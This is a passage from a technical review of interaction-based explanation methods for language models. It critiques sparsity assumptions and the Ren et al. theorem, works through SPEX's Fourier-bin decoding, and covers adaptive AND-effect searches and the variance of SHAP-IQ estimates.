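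The study treats this instability as a weakness of the models, but it is also expected from the formula for J(S). The measured effect of a set of question words includes every interaction between those words and the template, so replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" can change the effect even if the interactions among the question words alone stay the same. An explanation based on selected words therefore holds only for the exact wording of the rest of the prompt.

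Instability was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and with prompts that included worked examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. High-order interactions were the least stable, but noise alone could produce that pattern. The study ran the models with 16-bit numbers, and its high-order interactions involved at least nine of the 13 words used as variables, which makes their typical error at least 23 times that of a single output. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the differences between models, because those differences were largest among low-order interactions.

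### Are a few variables enough?

Lou and colleagues defend their choice of ten words by saying that they want to estimate the distribution and consistency of salient interactions, not to list them all. They write that a small set of meaningful variables is often sufficient for that purpose. The fine-tuning study states that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to capture how a model reaches its prediction. It cites extensive experiments but presents no data on this point. Wang and colleagues argue that the instructions in their dataset are usually short, so 13 words cover the main content.

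The argument from short instructions is the easiest to accept, because if an instruction has no more than 13 content words, selection leaves out only stop words, punctuation and the surrounding template. The argument gives little support for selecting words from a prompt with hundreds of them.

The argument about distributions is harder to defend, because selection changes the distribution in a predictable way. If a prompt has 20 content words and 100 interactions, all of order three, and the analyst selects ten words at random, about 11 of the interactions keep their order, 39 are counted in the effects of pairs, 39 in those of single words, and 11 in the starting output. The analyst would conclude that the model relies mostly on single words and pairs. Another random selection would give similar results, so the conclusion would look reliable. The analyst would have to increase n to find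 out whether it holds for the whole prompt.

A close match between the effects and the model's outputs can't settle the matter either, because it is tested only on masked inputs that leave the background intact.

Comparisons are more reliable than absolute numbers. If two models receive the same ten variables and the same background, the same selection rule distorts both results. A student that has fewer strong effects after distillation than before responds differently to those words. But it may not combine them differently, because training can also change how much a model relies on the template or the unselected words, which would also change the measured effects.

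Neither Lou and colleagues nor the fine-tuning study reports repeating an extraction with other words or a larger n. Wang and colleagues use 13 variables throughout, though they moved the line between simple and complex interactions from a third of the words to a fifth and to a half, and their findings didn't change. The prompt-sensitivity study tested its choices most thoroughly. It repeated its analysis on open-ended instructions, using either selected informative words or phrases merged from related words as variables, and reports the same conclusions about which kinds of models are more stable. Its ranking of the models also hardly changed when the threshold for salient interactions varied between 0.05 and 0.20. These checks support its general claims about models, but they don't show that a single prompt yields the same interactions under two different choices of variables, which a reader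 of an individual explanation needs to know.

Part of this test would require no new model calls. A 13-word extraction produces 8,192 outputs. For any three of the words, the 1,024 outputs computed with all three present form a complete ten-word extraction with those three words as background. Every input that Wang and colleagues processed therefore already contains 286 ten-word extractions, one for each choice of three words. Comparing these with the full result would show how much the interactions and their orders depend on which words are selected. For the prompts of Lou and colleagues, extending the extraction from ten words to 13 would take eight times as many model calls.

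## When a few interactions are enough

Any approximation on a long prompt relies on most effects being close to zero. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren and colleagues prove a theorem about when only a few AND effects are salient.

### The theorem

Let u(S) = v(S) − v(none) be the change in output from the fully masked prompt, and let ū(m) be the average of u over all sets of m kept words. The theorem has three conditions:

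1. Order limit: no set of more than M words has an effect, where M is smaller than n.
2. Rising average: ū(m) never falls as m grows.
3. Gradual decline: masking words doesn't lower the average too steeply. For some constant p > 0, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

Keeping half of the words preserves at least half of the average change in output if p = 1, and at least a quarter if p = 2.

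The proof works with A(k), the sum of all effects of order k. Write C(m,k) for the number of ways to choose k words from m. A given set of k words lies inside a random set of m words with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

ū(m) = Σ over k of [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A(k)

The rising average and the gradual decline keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p · ū(1), which restricts the sums A(k). To get from sums to counts, Ren and colleagues use η(k), the sum of the order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is close to 0 when positive and negative effects cancel. If R(k) effects of order k reach the threshold τ, then for p between 1 and 2

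R(k) ≤ ū(1) / (τ·|η(k)|) · |λ·n^(p+δ) + a|

where |λ| ≤ 1 and |a| < n, and δ is a correction that depends on how the effects of different orders offset each other. If δ and the fraction in front stay moderate, the number of salient effects of each order grows roughly as n^p, whereas the number of all effects doubles with each word. In the published version, Ren and colleagues report average values of p between 1.11 and 1.18 for three language models.

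The table uses p = 1.18 and invented values for the other parameters. A single word raises the log-odds by 0.5 on average, τ is 0.1, η is 0.2, λ is 1, and δ and a are 0. With these values, the bound is 25 · n^1.18.

| Words n | Bound for each order | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 20 | 860 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 5,700 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
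| 1,000 | 87,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.3 trillion |

With ten words, the bound exceeds the number of sets, so it rules nothing out. With a hundred words, it becomes useful from order three upwards.

The theorem's weak point is η. Suppose each of ten words has an effect of 1 and, at each size from two to nine words, equal numbers of sets have effects of +1 and −1. (One pair and one set of eight have an effect of 0, because there are 45 of each.) The effects cancel within each order above one, so ū(m) = m. All three conditions hold, with M = 9 and p = 1, but 1,020 effects are equally large. The theorem still holds, because η is 0 and the bound is infinite. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as an extreme case, but Lou and colleagues found that the interactions two models don't share largely cancel each other and far outnumber the shared ones.

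Ren and colleagues also compare the bound with actual counts. With ten words per sentence, the three models had 29, 51 and 30 salient AND effects on average, while the bounds were 198, 293 and 184. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of salient effects would stay within the bound even if the effects were random numbers. By definition, |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the sum of the absolute effects of order k, so the bound, evaluated exactly, is that sum divided by τ. An analyst also has to know every effect before calculating η. Because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, the order limit excluded only one of the 1,023 possible effects.

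### Prompts that break the conditions

The "never fails" example violates the condition that the average rises as more words are kept. The average is 0 with neither word, −1.5 with one and 1 with both. Negation can cause such a dip in any prompt, although with ten variables the other words may hide it.

Ren and colleagues checked this condition on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia. They first discarded passages on which the full prompt raised the log-odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. This filter favours the condition because it guarantees that the average ends well above its starting point. The average rose throughout for 85% to 90% of the remaining passages, depending on the model. Passages that failed the condition had 43 to 80 salient AND effects on average, compared with 29 to 51 for those that met it. Even 80 is few out of 1,023,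 so interactions can be sparse where the theorem doesn't apply.

The assumption of gradual decline is doubtful for instructions that work only when complete, such as an arithmetic problem that needs every number in it. Suppose the full problem raises the log-odds of the right answer by 5, and the average increase drops to 0.5 when one of ten parts is missing. Then (9/10)^p can be at most 0.1, so p must be at least about 22, and 10^22 is useless as a bound. Ren and colleagues found high values of p, from 9.9 to 19.7, in a small network trained to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

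Redundant evidence violates the order limit. If any one of ten clues in a prompt is enough to raise the score by 1, describing the score with AND effects takes all 1,023 of them, each +1 or −1. A prompt containing ten documents that state the same fact could behave like this. Ren and colleagues give the example of an image network that recognises the sky from any blue patch. They suggest treating such an OR relationship as a single concept and removing it before counting AND effects.

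To support the order limit, they show that high-order effects in the three language models were usually close to zero. However, they first applied noise shifts of up to 4% of the difference between the outputs on the full and fully masked prompts. In an AND effect of order eight, these shifts can total ten times that difference, so the shifts may also have removed real high-order effects.

### How many interactions studies find

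Lou and colleagues report that a prompt with ten variables usually has 50 to 150 salient interactions, or 2% to 7% of the 2,048 AND and OR effects. The reduction is smaller relative to the 1,024 model outputs being explained. The explanation has 5% to 15% as many numbers as there are outputs, and it must also specify which words belong to each effect.

For longer prompts, the growth rate of the number of salient interactions matters more than their share of all interactions. If 100 of 1,024 is typical at ten words and the share stays the same, a twenty-word prompt will have about 100,000 salient interactions, too many for any method that uses little compute. If the number grows as n^1.18, the prompt will have about 230. Counts at ten words are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

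Lou and colleagues also plotted the strengths of all effects in descending order for twelve combinations of model and dataset, with 20 prompts each. Every curve dropped sharply at first and soon approached zero. They merged the effects from all 20 prompts and divided them by the largest one, which can exaggerate the drop. If one prompt has an effect of 10 and no effect in the other 19 exceeds 1, all the effects from those 19 prompts fall in the bottom tenth of the plot, even if they are equally strong. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), a study of networks with some parameters removed, likewise merges 100 inputs and reports typically no more than 5,000 interactions in total, or an average of 50 per input.

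Finding only a few salient effects doesn't prove that those effects are enough. If an analyst keeps 100 of 2,048 effects and each of the others is 1% the size of the largest, the discarded effects could add up to about 19 times the largest effect if they all had the same sign. If their signs were random, their total would typically be less than half the largest effect.

### Does the method create the sparsity?

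Because the AND-OR procedure picks the description with the smallest sum of absolute effects, some effects will be zero whatever the model's outputs are. Linear programming theory shows that there is always a smallest-sum solution with no more non-zero effects than equations. With ten words, there are 1,023 equations and 2,046 effects, excluding the empty set, so at least half of the effects can be zero even if the outputs are random numbers. The permitted noise shifts and the salience threshold further reduce the number of effects counted.

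Chen and colleagues found that their optimised effects were sparser than plain AND effects, with each plain effect listed twice so that both lists had the same length. They present this as an advantage of the method, but it also confirms that optimisation produces some of the sparsity.

Ren and colleagues' counts of 29 to 51 are the best reply, because they extracted only AND effects and so had no spare effects to choose from. They did allow the 4% shifts, so their result means that a function with few salient effects matches the model's output to within 4% of the output range on every masked input. I.i.d. random outputs would probably not allow this, but that is an intuition, and an experiment would be more convincing.

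An analyst could run the experiment without new model calls by shuffling the 1,024 outputs of a prompt among its masked inputs and repeating the same optimisation. If the shuffled outputs also gave 50 to 150 salient interactions, the original count would not be evidence about the model. A second control would be a network with random weights. Unlike the shuffled outputs, its output may change quite smoothly as words disappear, and it might have few high-order effects for that reason alone. If its interactions were as sparse as a trained model's, sparsity would not be evidence of learned concepts. Lou and colleagues report neither control. Ren and colleagues' proof that noise builds up in large sets covers only AND effects, not the results of the AND-OR optimiser.

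OR effects can make a description easier to understand as well as shorter. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron outputs the number of kept words minus one, or 0 if there are none. With ten words, all 1,013 sets of two or more words have an AND effect of +1 or −1. If OR effects are allowed, eleven effects describe the neuron exactly: +1 for each word, and an OR effect of −1 for all ten together.

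The same neuron shows why a limited number of neurons doesn't limit the number of AND effects. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed a network that does have such a limit, unlike ordinary language models. Each of its units responds to a fixed set of inputs and outputs zero if any of them is masked. Each unit therefore has exactly one AND effect, and since the network's output is a weighted sum of its units, the network can't have more effects than units.

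### Sparse interactions can be hard to find

Suppose a model's score is 5 when all n words are present and 0 otherwise. As Ren and colleagues note in their list of axioms, a function like this has exactly one AND effect, that of the full set, so its explanation is as sparse as possible. But an analyst who masks words at random will need 2^n calls on average to find the one input that reveals the effect, or about a million for twenty words. Searching among Fourier coefficients doesn't help, because the effect is spread over all 2^n of them, and with twenty words each is only about 0.000005 in size. A surrogate that always predicts 0 would be right on all of the roughly one million inputs except the full prompt.

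The analyst does know the prompt, however, and can run the model on all of it and then remove one word at a time. These n + 1 calls show that every word is necessary, but they identify the effect only if the analyst already knows that there is just one. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for descriptions suited to items that complement or replace each other. If only k coefficients are non-zero, the paper's algorithms need at most nk − k·log₂k + k calls, under mild conditions on the coefficients. This is n + 1 calls for k = 1, and about 9,400 for 100 words and 100 non-zero coefficients.

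Some conditions of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose that a prompt has twenty words and the score is 5 when ten particular words are kept and the other ten are masked, and 0 otherwise. This function is very sparse, since only 1,024 of its AND effects, or 0.1%, are non-zero. But the effects sum to 0 on every other input, including the full prompt. Without a hint, an analyst using any strategy would need about half a million calls on average to find the one input with a non-zero score. A language model is unlikely to behave like this, but sparsity alone doesn't rule it out.

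### What makes the search feasible

A limit on order excludes both of these hard cases because every effect within the limit is active in many masked inputs. An AND effect of three words is active in one in eight random masked inputs, or about 250 of 2,000 random calls. An effect of ten words is active in about two of them, and an effect of twenty words almost certainly in none. The limit also shortens the list of candidates, to 166,751 for sets of up to three out of a hundred words. Sparse recovery algorithms can then look for the few large effects without testing each candidate separately. However, the search will miss any effect above the limit, which is a serious risk for the arithmetic problem in which every number matters.

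Hierarchy is a different kind of restriction. It means that a set of words is likely to have a large effect only if its smaller subsets do too, so the search can start with single words and build larger sets from those that matter. If ten of a hundred words matter on their own, and the analyst tests only pairs in which both words do, there are 45 pairs to test instead of 4,950. If at least one word in each pair has to matter, there are 945.

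Whether hierarchy is plausible depends on whether interactions are described as AND effects or Fourier coefficients. In Li and Zhang's example "green hand", neither word may suggest "beginner" on its own, in which case a search that starts from the AND effects of single words would miss the pair. The pair is easier to find in the Fourier description. If its AND effect is c and there are no other effects, the pair has a Fourier coefficient of c/4 and each word has one of −c/4, because masking either word lowers the average output. More generally, an isolated AND effect of k words gives every subset of those words a Fourier coefficient of size c/2^k, so a search can use the smaller sets to find the larger one.

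Other effects can still disturb this pattern. In "never fails", the pair has the largest Fourier coefficient, but the coefficient for "fails" alone is 0. A search that requires both words to matter individually would discard the pair, while one that requires only one of them to matter would keep it.

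## Recovering interactions from designed masks

When a prompt has few large effects and most of them involve few words, an analyst can choose masked inputs so that each output mixes many effects in a known way, then separate the effects by computation instead of testing candidate sets one at a time. A group at Berkeley has developed two such algorithms. The first searches among AND effects and works poorly on real models. The second, SPEX, searches among Fourier coefficients and handles a thousand words with about 40,000 model calls.

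### Searching among AND effects

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) introduced the sparse Möbius transform, which uses the fact that masking a word removes every AND effect that includes it. The analyst picks b groups of words and runs the model on 2^b inputs, each masking a different combination of groups and keeping the rest of the words. Applying the AND formula to these outputs, with groups in place of words, gives 2^b sums, called bins. Each bin adds up the effects of all sets that include words from every group in one particular combination and from no other group, much like the merged effects of whole sentences. If there are few large effects and enough bins, many bins contain only one large effect.

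To find out which words that effect involves, the analyst repeats all the calls with one more word masked. If the effect includes the word, the bin's value drops to zero; otherwise it stays the same. Any other change means the bin contains several effects. Checking every word takes n repeats, but if no effect involves more than t words, the analyst can mask many words at once and needs only about t·log n repeats. This technique, called group testing, was proposed in the 1940s for screening soldiers' pooled blood samples. When several effects share a bin, the analyst tries a second grouping, identifies the effects that are alone in a bin there, and subtracts them from the shared bins in the first grouping.

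The paper's worked example uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", reduced to its four largest effects. The method recovers them with 56 calls, while testing every subset of the six words takes 64. The savings grow quickly with the length of the text. If K effects are scattered at random over all possible sets, the number of calls grows in proportion to K·n, or to K·t·log n if the effects involve at most t words. Kang and colleagues prove that the probability of exact recovery approaches 1 as n and K grow. In simulations with 100 artificial effects, the method recovered all of them with up to 1,000 variables.

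They also tested it on two BERT classifiers with about 20 variables, few enough to compute every effect for comparison. They measured faithfulness, or R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs over masked inputs that the recovered effects reproduce. On film reviews, the recovered effects were much more faithful than the same number of single-word scores. On multiple-choice questions with sentences as variables, the two differed little, probably because one sentence usually contains the answer. An R² close to 1 required up to a few thousand effects, a small fraction of the million or so possible ones but far more than the 50 to 150 salient interactions that Lou and colleagues count for ten words.

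A year later, Kang and colleagues wrote in their SPEX paper that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the AND description amplifies noise. The bins are signed sums of outputs, so their errors grow as those of large AND effects do. With eight groups, a typical error of σ in each output becomes up to 16σ in a bin. The 2024 proof avoids this problem by assuming that noise of a fixed size is added to the bins instead of to the model's outputs. In the noisy case, it also assumes that all non-zero effects are equally large, although the paper states that a minimum size should be enough in practice.

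The assumption of randomly scattered effects is doubtful for language too. The 2024 paper acknowledges that two words with a strong joint effect are likely to appear together in important sets of three. Its published abstract calls the setting "idealized", which seems fair.

### SPEX on four words

SPEX also uses bins but fills them with Fourier coefficients, which measure how the output depends on whether an odd or even number of a set's words are present. Each bin is an average of outputs instead of a signed sum, so errors shrink. With 256 outputs per grouping, an error of σ in each output becomes σ/16 in each bin.

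Suppose a prompt has four words and only two non-zero coefficients, 3 for the set {1,2} and 2 for the set {3}. The analyst doesn't know this. The output for any set T of kept words is ±3 ± 2. The 3 has a minus sign if T contains exactly one of words 1 and 2, and the 2 has a minus sign if T contains word 3.

The analyst picks two random groups of words, A = {1,3} and B = {3,4}, and makes four calls, keeping no words in the first, the words in A in the second, the words in B in the third, and the words in exactly one of the two groups, {1,4}, in the fourth. The outputs are 5, −5, 1 and −1. Applying the Fourier formula to these four numbers gives four bins. Each of the 16 coefficients falls into one bin, depending on whether its set shares an odd or even number of words with A and with B. For example, the bin for sets that share an odd number of words with A and an even number with B has the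 value (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.

The analyst now knows that this bin contains something of size 3, but four sets belong to it. To find the right one, the analyst repeats the four calls with word 1 flipped, so that it is masked in the calls that kept it and kept in the calls that masked it. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes word 1 and leaves the others unchanged. SPEX calls such a change a shift. Flipping each of the four words in turn gives the following values.

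| Bin | Sets in the bin | No shift | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even A, even B | none, {2}, {1,3,4}, {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd A, even B | {1}, {1,2}, {3,4}, {2,3,4} | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| even A, odd B | {4}, {2,4}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd A, odd B | {3}, {2,3}, {1,4}, {1,2,4} | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

In the second row, the sign changes when word 1 or word 2 flips, so the set is {1,2}. In the last row, it changes only when word 3 flips, so the set is {3}. Several of the shifted inputs coincide, so the procedure takes 12 different calls instead of the 16 needed for an exact extraction. Because SPEX uses only the signs at this stage, it still works if small coefficients in the same bin turn a 3 into 2.8 or 3.1.

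Other groups could have put both large coefficients into the same bin. With A = {1,3} and B = {2,3}, the sets {1,2} and {3} each share an odd number of elements with A and with B, and their bin has the values 5, −1, −1, 1, 5. These differ in size, so the bin contains more than one coefficient. If another grouping has already identified the 3 for {1,2}, the analyst can subtract its pattern 3, −3, −3, 3, 3. This leaves 2, 2, 2, −2, 2, which is the pattern of {3}. SPEX repeats such subtractions across three random groupings until no bin yields a new coefficient, a step the paper calls message passing.

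### From four words to a thousand

Flipping words one at a time would take a thousand shifts for a thousand words. If every important set had only one word, ten shifts would be enough. The analyst could number the words in binary, then flip all the words whose first digit is 1 in the first shift, all those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. The ten signs would give the digits of the word's number.

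For sets of several words, SPEX uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, to choose which groups to flip. A BCH code normally adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can repair a few wrong digits. SPEX treats the unknown set of words as the message and the observed signs as its check digits. About t·log₂(n) shifts are enough to identify any set of up to t words.

Kang and colleagues set t to 5, since the large coefficients in their experiments mostly involved fewer than five words. Basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. SPEX can therefore identify a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a set of five words only if every sign is right. Soft decoding improves on this by retrying with the least certain signs reversed. After decoding, SPEX checks that the set belongs to the bin. With 256 bins, a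 random wrong set would pass this check once in 256 times.

The number of calls is roughly C·2^b·t·log₂(n), where C is the number of groupings and 2^b is the number of bins in each. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000, this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97, or about 38,000. The actual number is 43,008, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. The code for 1,000 words has 55 shifts, each requiring a round of 768 calls, and the unshifted inputs add one more round, for a total of 56.

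| Words | Calls with 16 bins per grouping | With 64 bins | With 256 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

Lengthening the prompt from 36 words to 974 only doubles the number of calls, and all of them can run in parallel because no mask depends on an earlier output. The method has no advantage on short prompts. With 256 bins, exact extraction takes fewer calls for prompts of up to 14 words.

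The number of large coefficients limits SPEX. If there are 100, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in a given grouping, and only 3% are never alone in any of the three groupings. With 500, the chance of being alone falls to 14%, and the algorithm depends almost entirely on successful subtraction. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the coefficients aren't sparse. They leave its theoretical analysis to future work, so the evidence that it finds the large coefficients is experimental, whereas the 2024 algorithm has a proof. They also report that the earlier sparse Fourier algorithm from which they derived SPEX failed on every problem in the paper.

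### Results on long prompts

Kang and colleagues used three datasets. Sentiment contains 160 film reviews of up to about 2,000 words, which the small classifier DistilBERT labels as positive or negative. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, whose sentences are the variables. DROP questions require operations such as counting, adding or sorting based on a paragraph, whose words are the variables. For HotpotQA and DROP, they took 100 examples each and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, stored with 8-bit numbers to save memory. On Sentiment, the value function was the classifier's raw score for "positive"; on the other two datasets, it measured how likely the language model was to produce its original answer.

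They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per example. The table compares SPEX with Banzhaf values, which give each variable one number, and with Faith-Banzhaf, which fits an effect to every set up to a chosen order. Faith-Banzhaf quickly becomes too slow as n grows, so the table lists the highest order they could run. The last column gives the average number of Fourier coefficients SPEX found.

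| Dataset and number of variables | SPEX | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) | 209 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow | 118 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 77 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | too slow | 59 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow | 57 |
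| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow | 73 |

SPEX beat single-variable scores in every row. On the longest reviews it did so with 82 coefficients, while Banzhaf values need more than a thousand. Where an exhaustive fit is possible, it sometimes does better than SPEX. On HotpotQA with 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.72 and SPEX 0.67. On inputs with 64 or more variables, SPEX's advantage over single-variable scores ranges from 0.04 to 0.24, and on DROP with 256 to 511 words the interactions hardly helped.

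The last column counts the coefficients that SPEX found with a fixed number of bins, which may be well below the number that matter. For Sentiment, the average count falls from 370 in reviews of 8 to 15 words to 82 in the longest ones, but this doesn't show that longer prompts depend on fewer interactions. R² also falls, from 1.00 to 0.71, so SPEX is missing more of the model's behaviour. A long review may spread its influence over many coefficients that are each too small to decode.

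In a second test, Kang and colleagues used each method to pick the r variables whose joint removal would change the output most, then removed them and measured the change. With 32 to 63 variables, SPEX did better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA and about as well as second-order methods on Sentiment. On longer inputs, it did better than single-variable scores on all three datasets. But with fewer calls, Butler and colleagues found that SPEX did better than a simple linear fit at this task only on Sentiment, which is one reason they developed its successor, ProxySPEX.

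The third test used HotpotQA's annotations, in which people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues calculated what share of the sentences in each of the ten strongest interactions people had marked, then averaged those shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, a similar method based on Shapley values, at every number of calls they tried. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three marked sentences.

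That example is impressive because there are 341,376 possible sets of three. The average score is less demanding, because an interaction gets a full score if people marked every sentence in it, even if it leaves out other marked sentences. A method can therefore score well without finding all the sentences that work together. The annotations also show what a person needs to answer the question, but a model that knew the answer from its training data could ignore the marked sentences. An accurate explanation of that model would then score badly.

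SPEX is now easy to try. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SPEX code is part of SHAP-IQ, a public software library for interaction methods.

### What the conversion to AND effects loses

SPEX returns Fourier coefficients, so the analyst still has to convert them to AND effects:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over R ⊇ S of F(R)

This multiplies every error by 2^|S| and needs the coefficients of all sets that contain S, including those that SPEX didn't find. Suppose each coefficient has an independent error of 0.01, and SPEX found coefficients for 20 sets that contain a certain pair of words. The pair's AND effect then has a typical error of 4 × √20 × 0.01, or about 0.18.

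Missing coefficients can do more damage. Take a prompt in which five words have a joint AND effect of 1 and nothing else matters. This single effect corresponds to 32 Fourier coefficients of size 1/32, or about 0.03, one for each subset of the five words. Suppose that SPEX recovers 31 of them perfectly and misses only the one for all five words. The conversion then gives these AND effects:

| Words in the set | Number of sets | True AND effect | After conversion |
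|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.0625 |

The only real interaction is missing from the result, which instead contains 30 false ones. All 30 exceed 5% of the largest, so the usual threshold would keep them. Yet the surrogate, the simple function built from the recovered coefficients, is off by only 0.03 on every masked input, and its R² is 97%. A high R² means that the Fourier coefficients are accurate as a whole, but the AND effects of large sets can still be wrong.

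This can happen systematically. With t = 5, the decoder's guarantee does not cover the coefficient of a six-word set. If SPEX misses that coefficient of a six-word AND effect but finds those of all the smaller sets, the analyst will see six five-word effects of half the true size. Even the coefficients of the smaller sets are hard to find, because each of the 64 coefficients is only 1/64 the size of the effect and together they occupy many of the bins. The 82 coefficients that SPEX found in an average long review would be enough to describe two separate five-word AND effects, with about 20 left over for everything else.

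Shortening the list to make it readable also loses information. *ProxySPEX* extracts Fourier coefficients from decision trees fitted to the model's outputs and keeps only the largest. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) compares it with a method that calculates interactions directly from the trees. As ProxySPEX keeps more coefficients, its results approach those of the direct method, but converting the coefficients into interactions takes much more computation.

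SPEX's masks are another reason to distrust converted AND effects. Nearly every call keeps about half of the words, so for a thousand-word prompt almost all inputs contain between 450 and 550 words. But the AND effect of a pair is defined by the model's outputs when all other words are masked. The conversion therefore extrapolates from half-masked prompts to almost empty ones, where SPEX has hardly any data.

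An analyst can instead use the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the joint effect of a set S averaged with equal weight over all combinations of the other words. It equals (−2)^|S| · F(S). This still multiplies errors by 2^|S|, but it needs only one coefficient, so the error for the pair in the example above would be 0.04 instead of 0.18. The index measures something different, namely how the words in S combine on average when about half of the prompt is present.

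If the analyst wants AND effects, it is safer to use SPEX only to find candidate sets, then calculate each set's effect from the definition. A set of five words takes 32 further calls, so 82 sets of up to five words take at most 2,624, which adds up to 6% to the original 43,008. This corrects the size of each effect and exposes false ones, but it can't recover a set that SPEX missed.

### Adaptive searches for AND effects

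Because one AND effect can take up so many Fourier coefficients, members of the same group have returned to searching for AND effects directly. In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the 2024 algorithm's assumption of randomly placed effects restrictive. They remove it by choosing each mask based on earlier outputs.

The algorithm first masks a group of words and compares the output with the full prompt's output. The difference is the sum of all AND effects that involve the group. If it is zero, the algorithm discards those effects. Otherwise, it splits them with another mask and repeats the process until each effect is isolated. For s effects of at most d words each in a prompt of n words, the number of calls grows as s·d·log(n/d). With 100 effects of up to five words in a thousand-word prompt, this expression is about 3,800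 (using base-2 logarithms), but the actual number of calls also depends on an unknown constant factor. The calls have to run mostly in sequence, so a search could take longer than SPEX even with fewer calls. A second version needs more calls but can run them in larger batches.

The paper also explains why fitting AND effects to random masks is difficult. To distinguish the effect of nine words from that of the same nine plus one more, an analyst needs masks that keep the nine and remove the tenth. If each word has a 50% chance of staying, only one mask in 1,024 does this. Raising that chance makes such masks more common up to a point, but the two effects then appear together nearly every time, so they are hard to separate.

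The adaptive search has two serious limitations for language models. It requires exact outputs, and Erginbas and colleagues list robustness to noise as an open question. It also assumes that the effects in a group never cancel, but the effects of redundant words can. In the "boring and disappointing" review, the AND effects of "boring" (−2) and of the pair (+2) sum to zero, so the algorithm would discard both. It would then predict a neutral score for a review that keeps only "boring", when the true score is −2. The paper tests the method on digital circuits and metabolic networks, where all effects have the same sign and can't cancel.

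## Fitting a proxy model to random masks

SPEX requires masks designed for its decoder. An analyst can instead draw masks at random, run the model on the masked inputs and estimate the interactions from the outputs. The simplest estimate is a weighted average of the outputs, but it is far too noisy on long prompts. A better approach is to train a second model, which takes much less compute to run, to predict the first model's outputs on masked inputs. The analyst then extracts the interactions from this proxy without running the first model again.

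### Why averaging random outputs fails

The Shapley interaction index of a set S averages the joint effect of S over all contexts. Measuring the joint effect of three words in one context takes eight model calls, and those calls say little about any other three words. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearrange the sum so that every output counts towards every set:

index of S = Σ over T ⊆ N of w(T, S) · (v(T) − v(none))

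The weight w(T, S) depends only on the sizes of T and S and on how many words they share, so a single model call updates the estimates for all sets. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average and approach the true values as the number of calls grows.

The problem is how slowly they approach them. Thies and colleagues prove a bound on the variance in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They assume that the analyst draws masks so that every number of kept words is equally likely. For a set of k words, with k at least 2, the variance of the estimate is then at most

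constant × (largest output)² × n^(k−1) / m

where m is the number of model calls. For three words in a prompt of 1,000, n^(k−1) is a million. With 10,000 calls, the standard deviation can be around ten times the largest output. Bringing it down to a tenth of the largest output would take about 100 million calls.

A few unusual masks cause most of this variance. The index of three words depends heavily on the mask that keeps exactly those three, but 166 million masks keep three words, so a random draw will almost certainly miss the right one. To be correct on average, the estimator has to give such a mask an enormous weight when it is drawn. Among 10,000 masks, about ten will keep exactly three words, and each adds about 17,000 times its output to the estimate for its three words. A list of the strongest triples would therefore mostly show which small masks the analyst drew.

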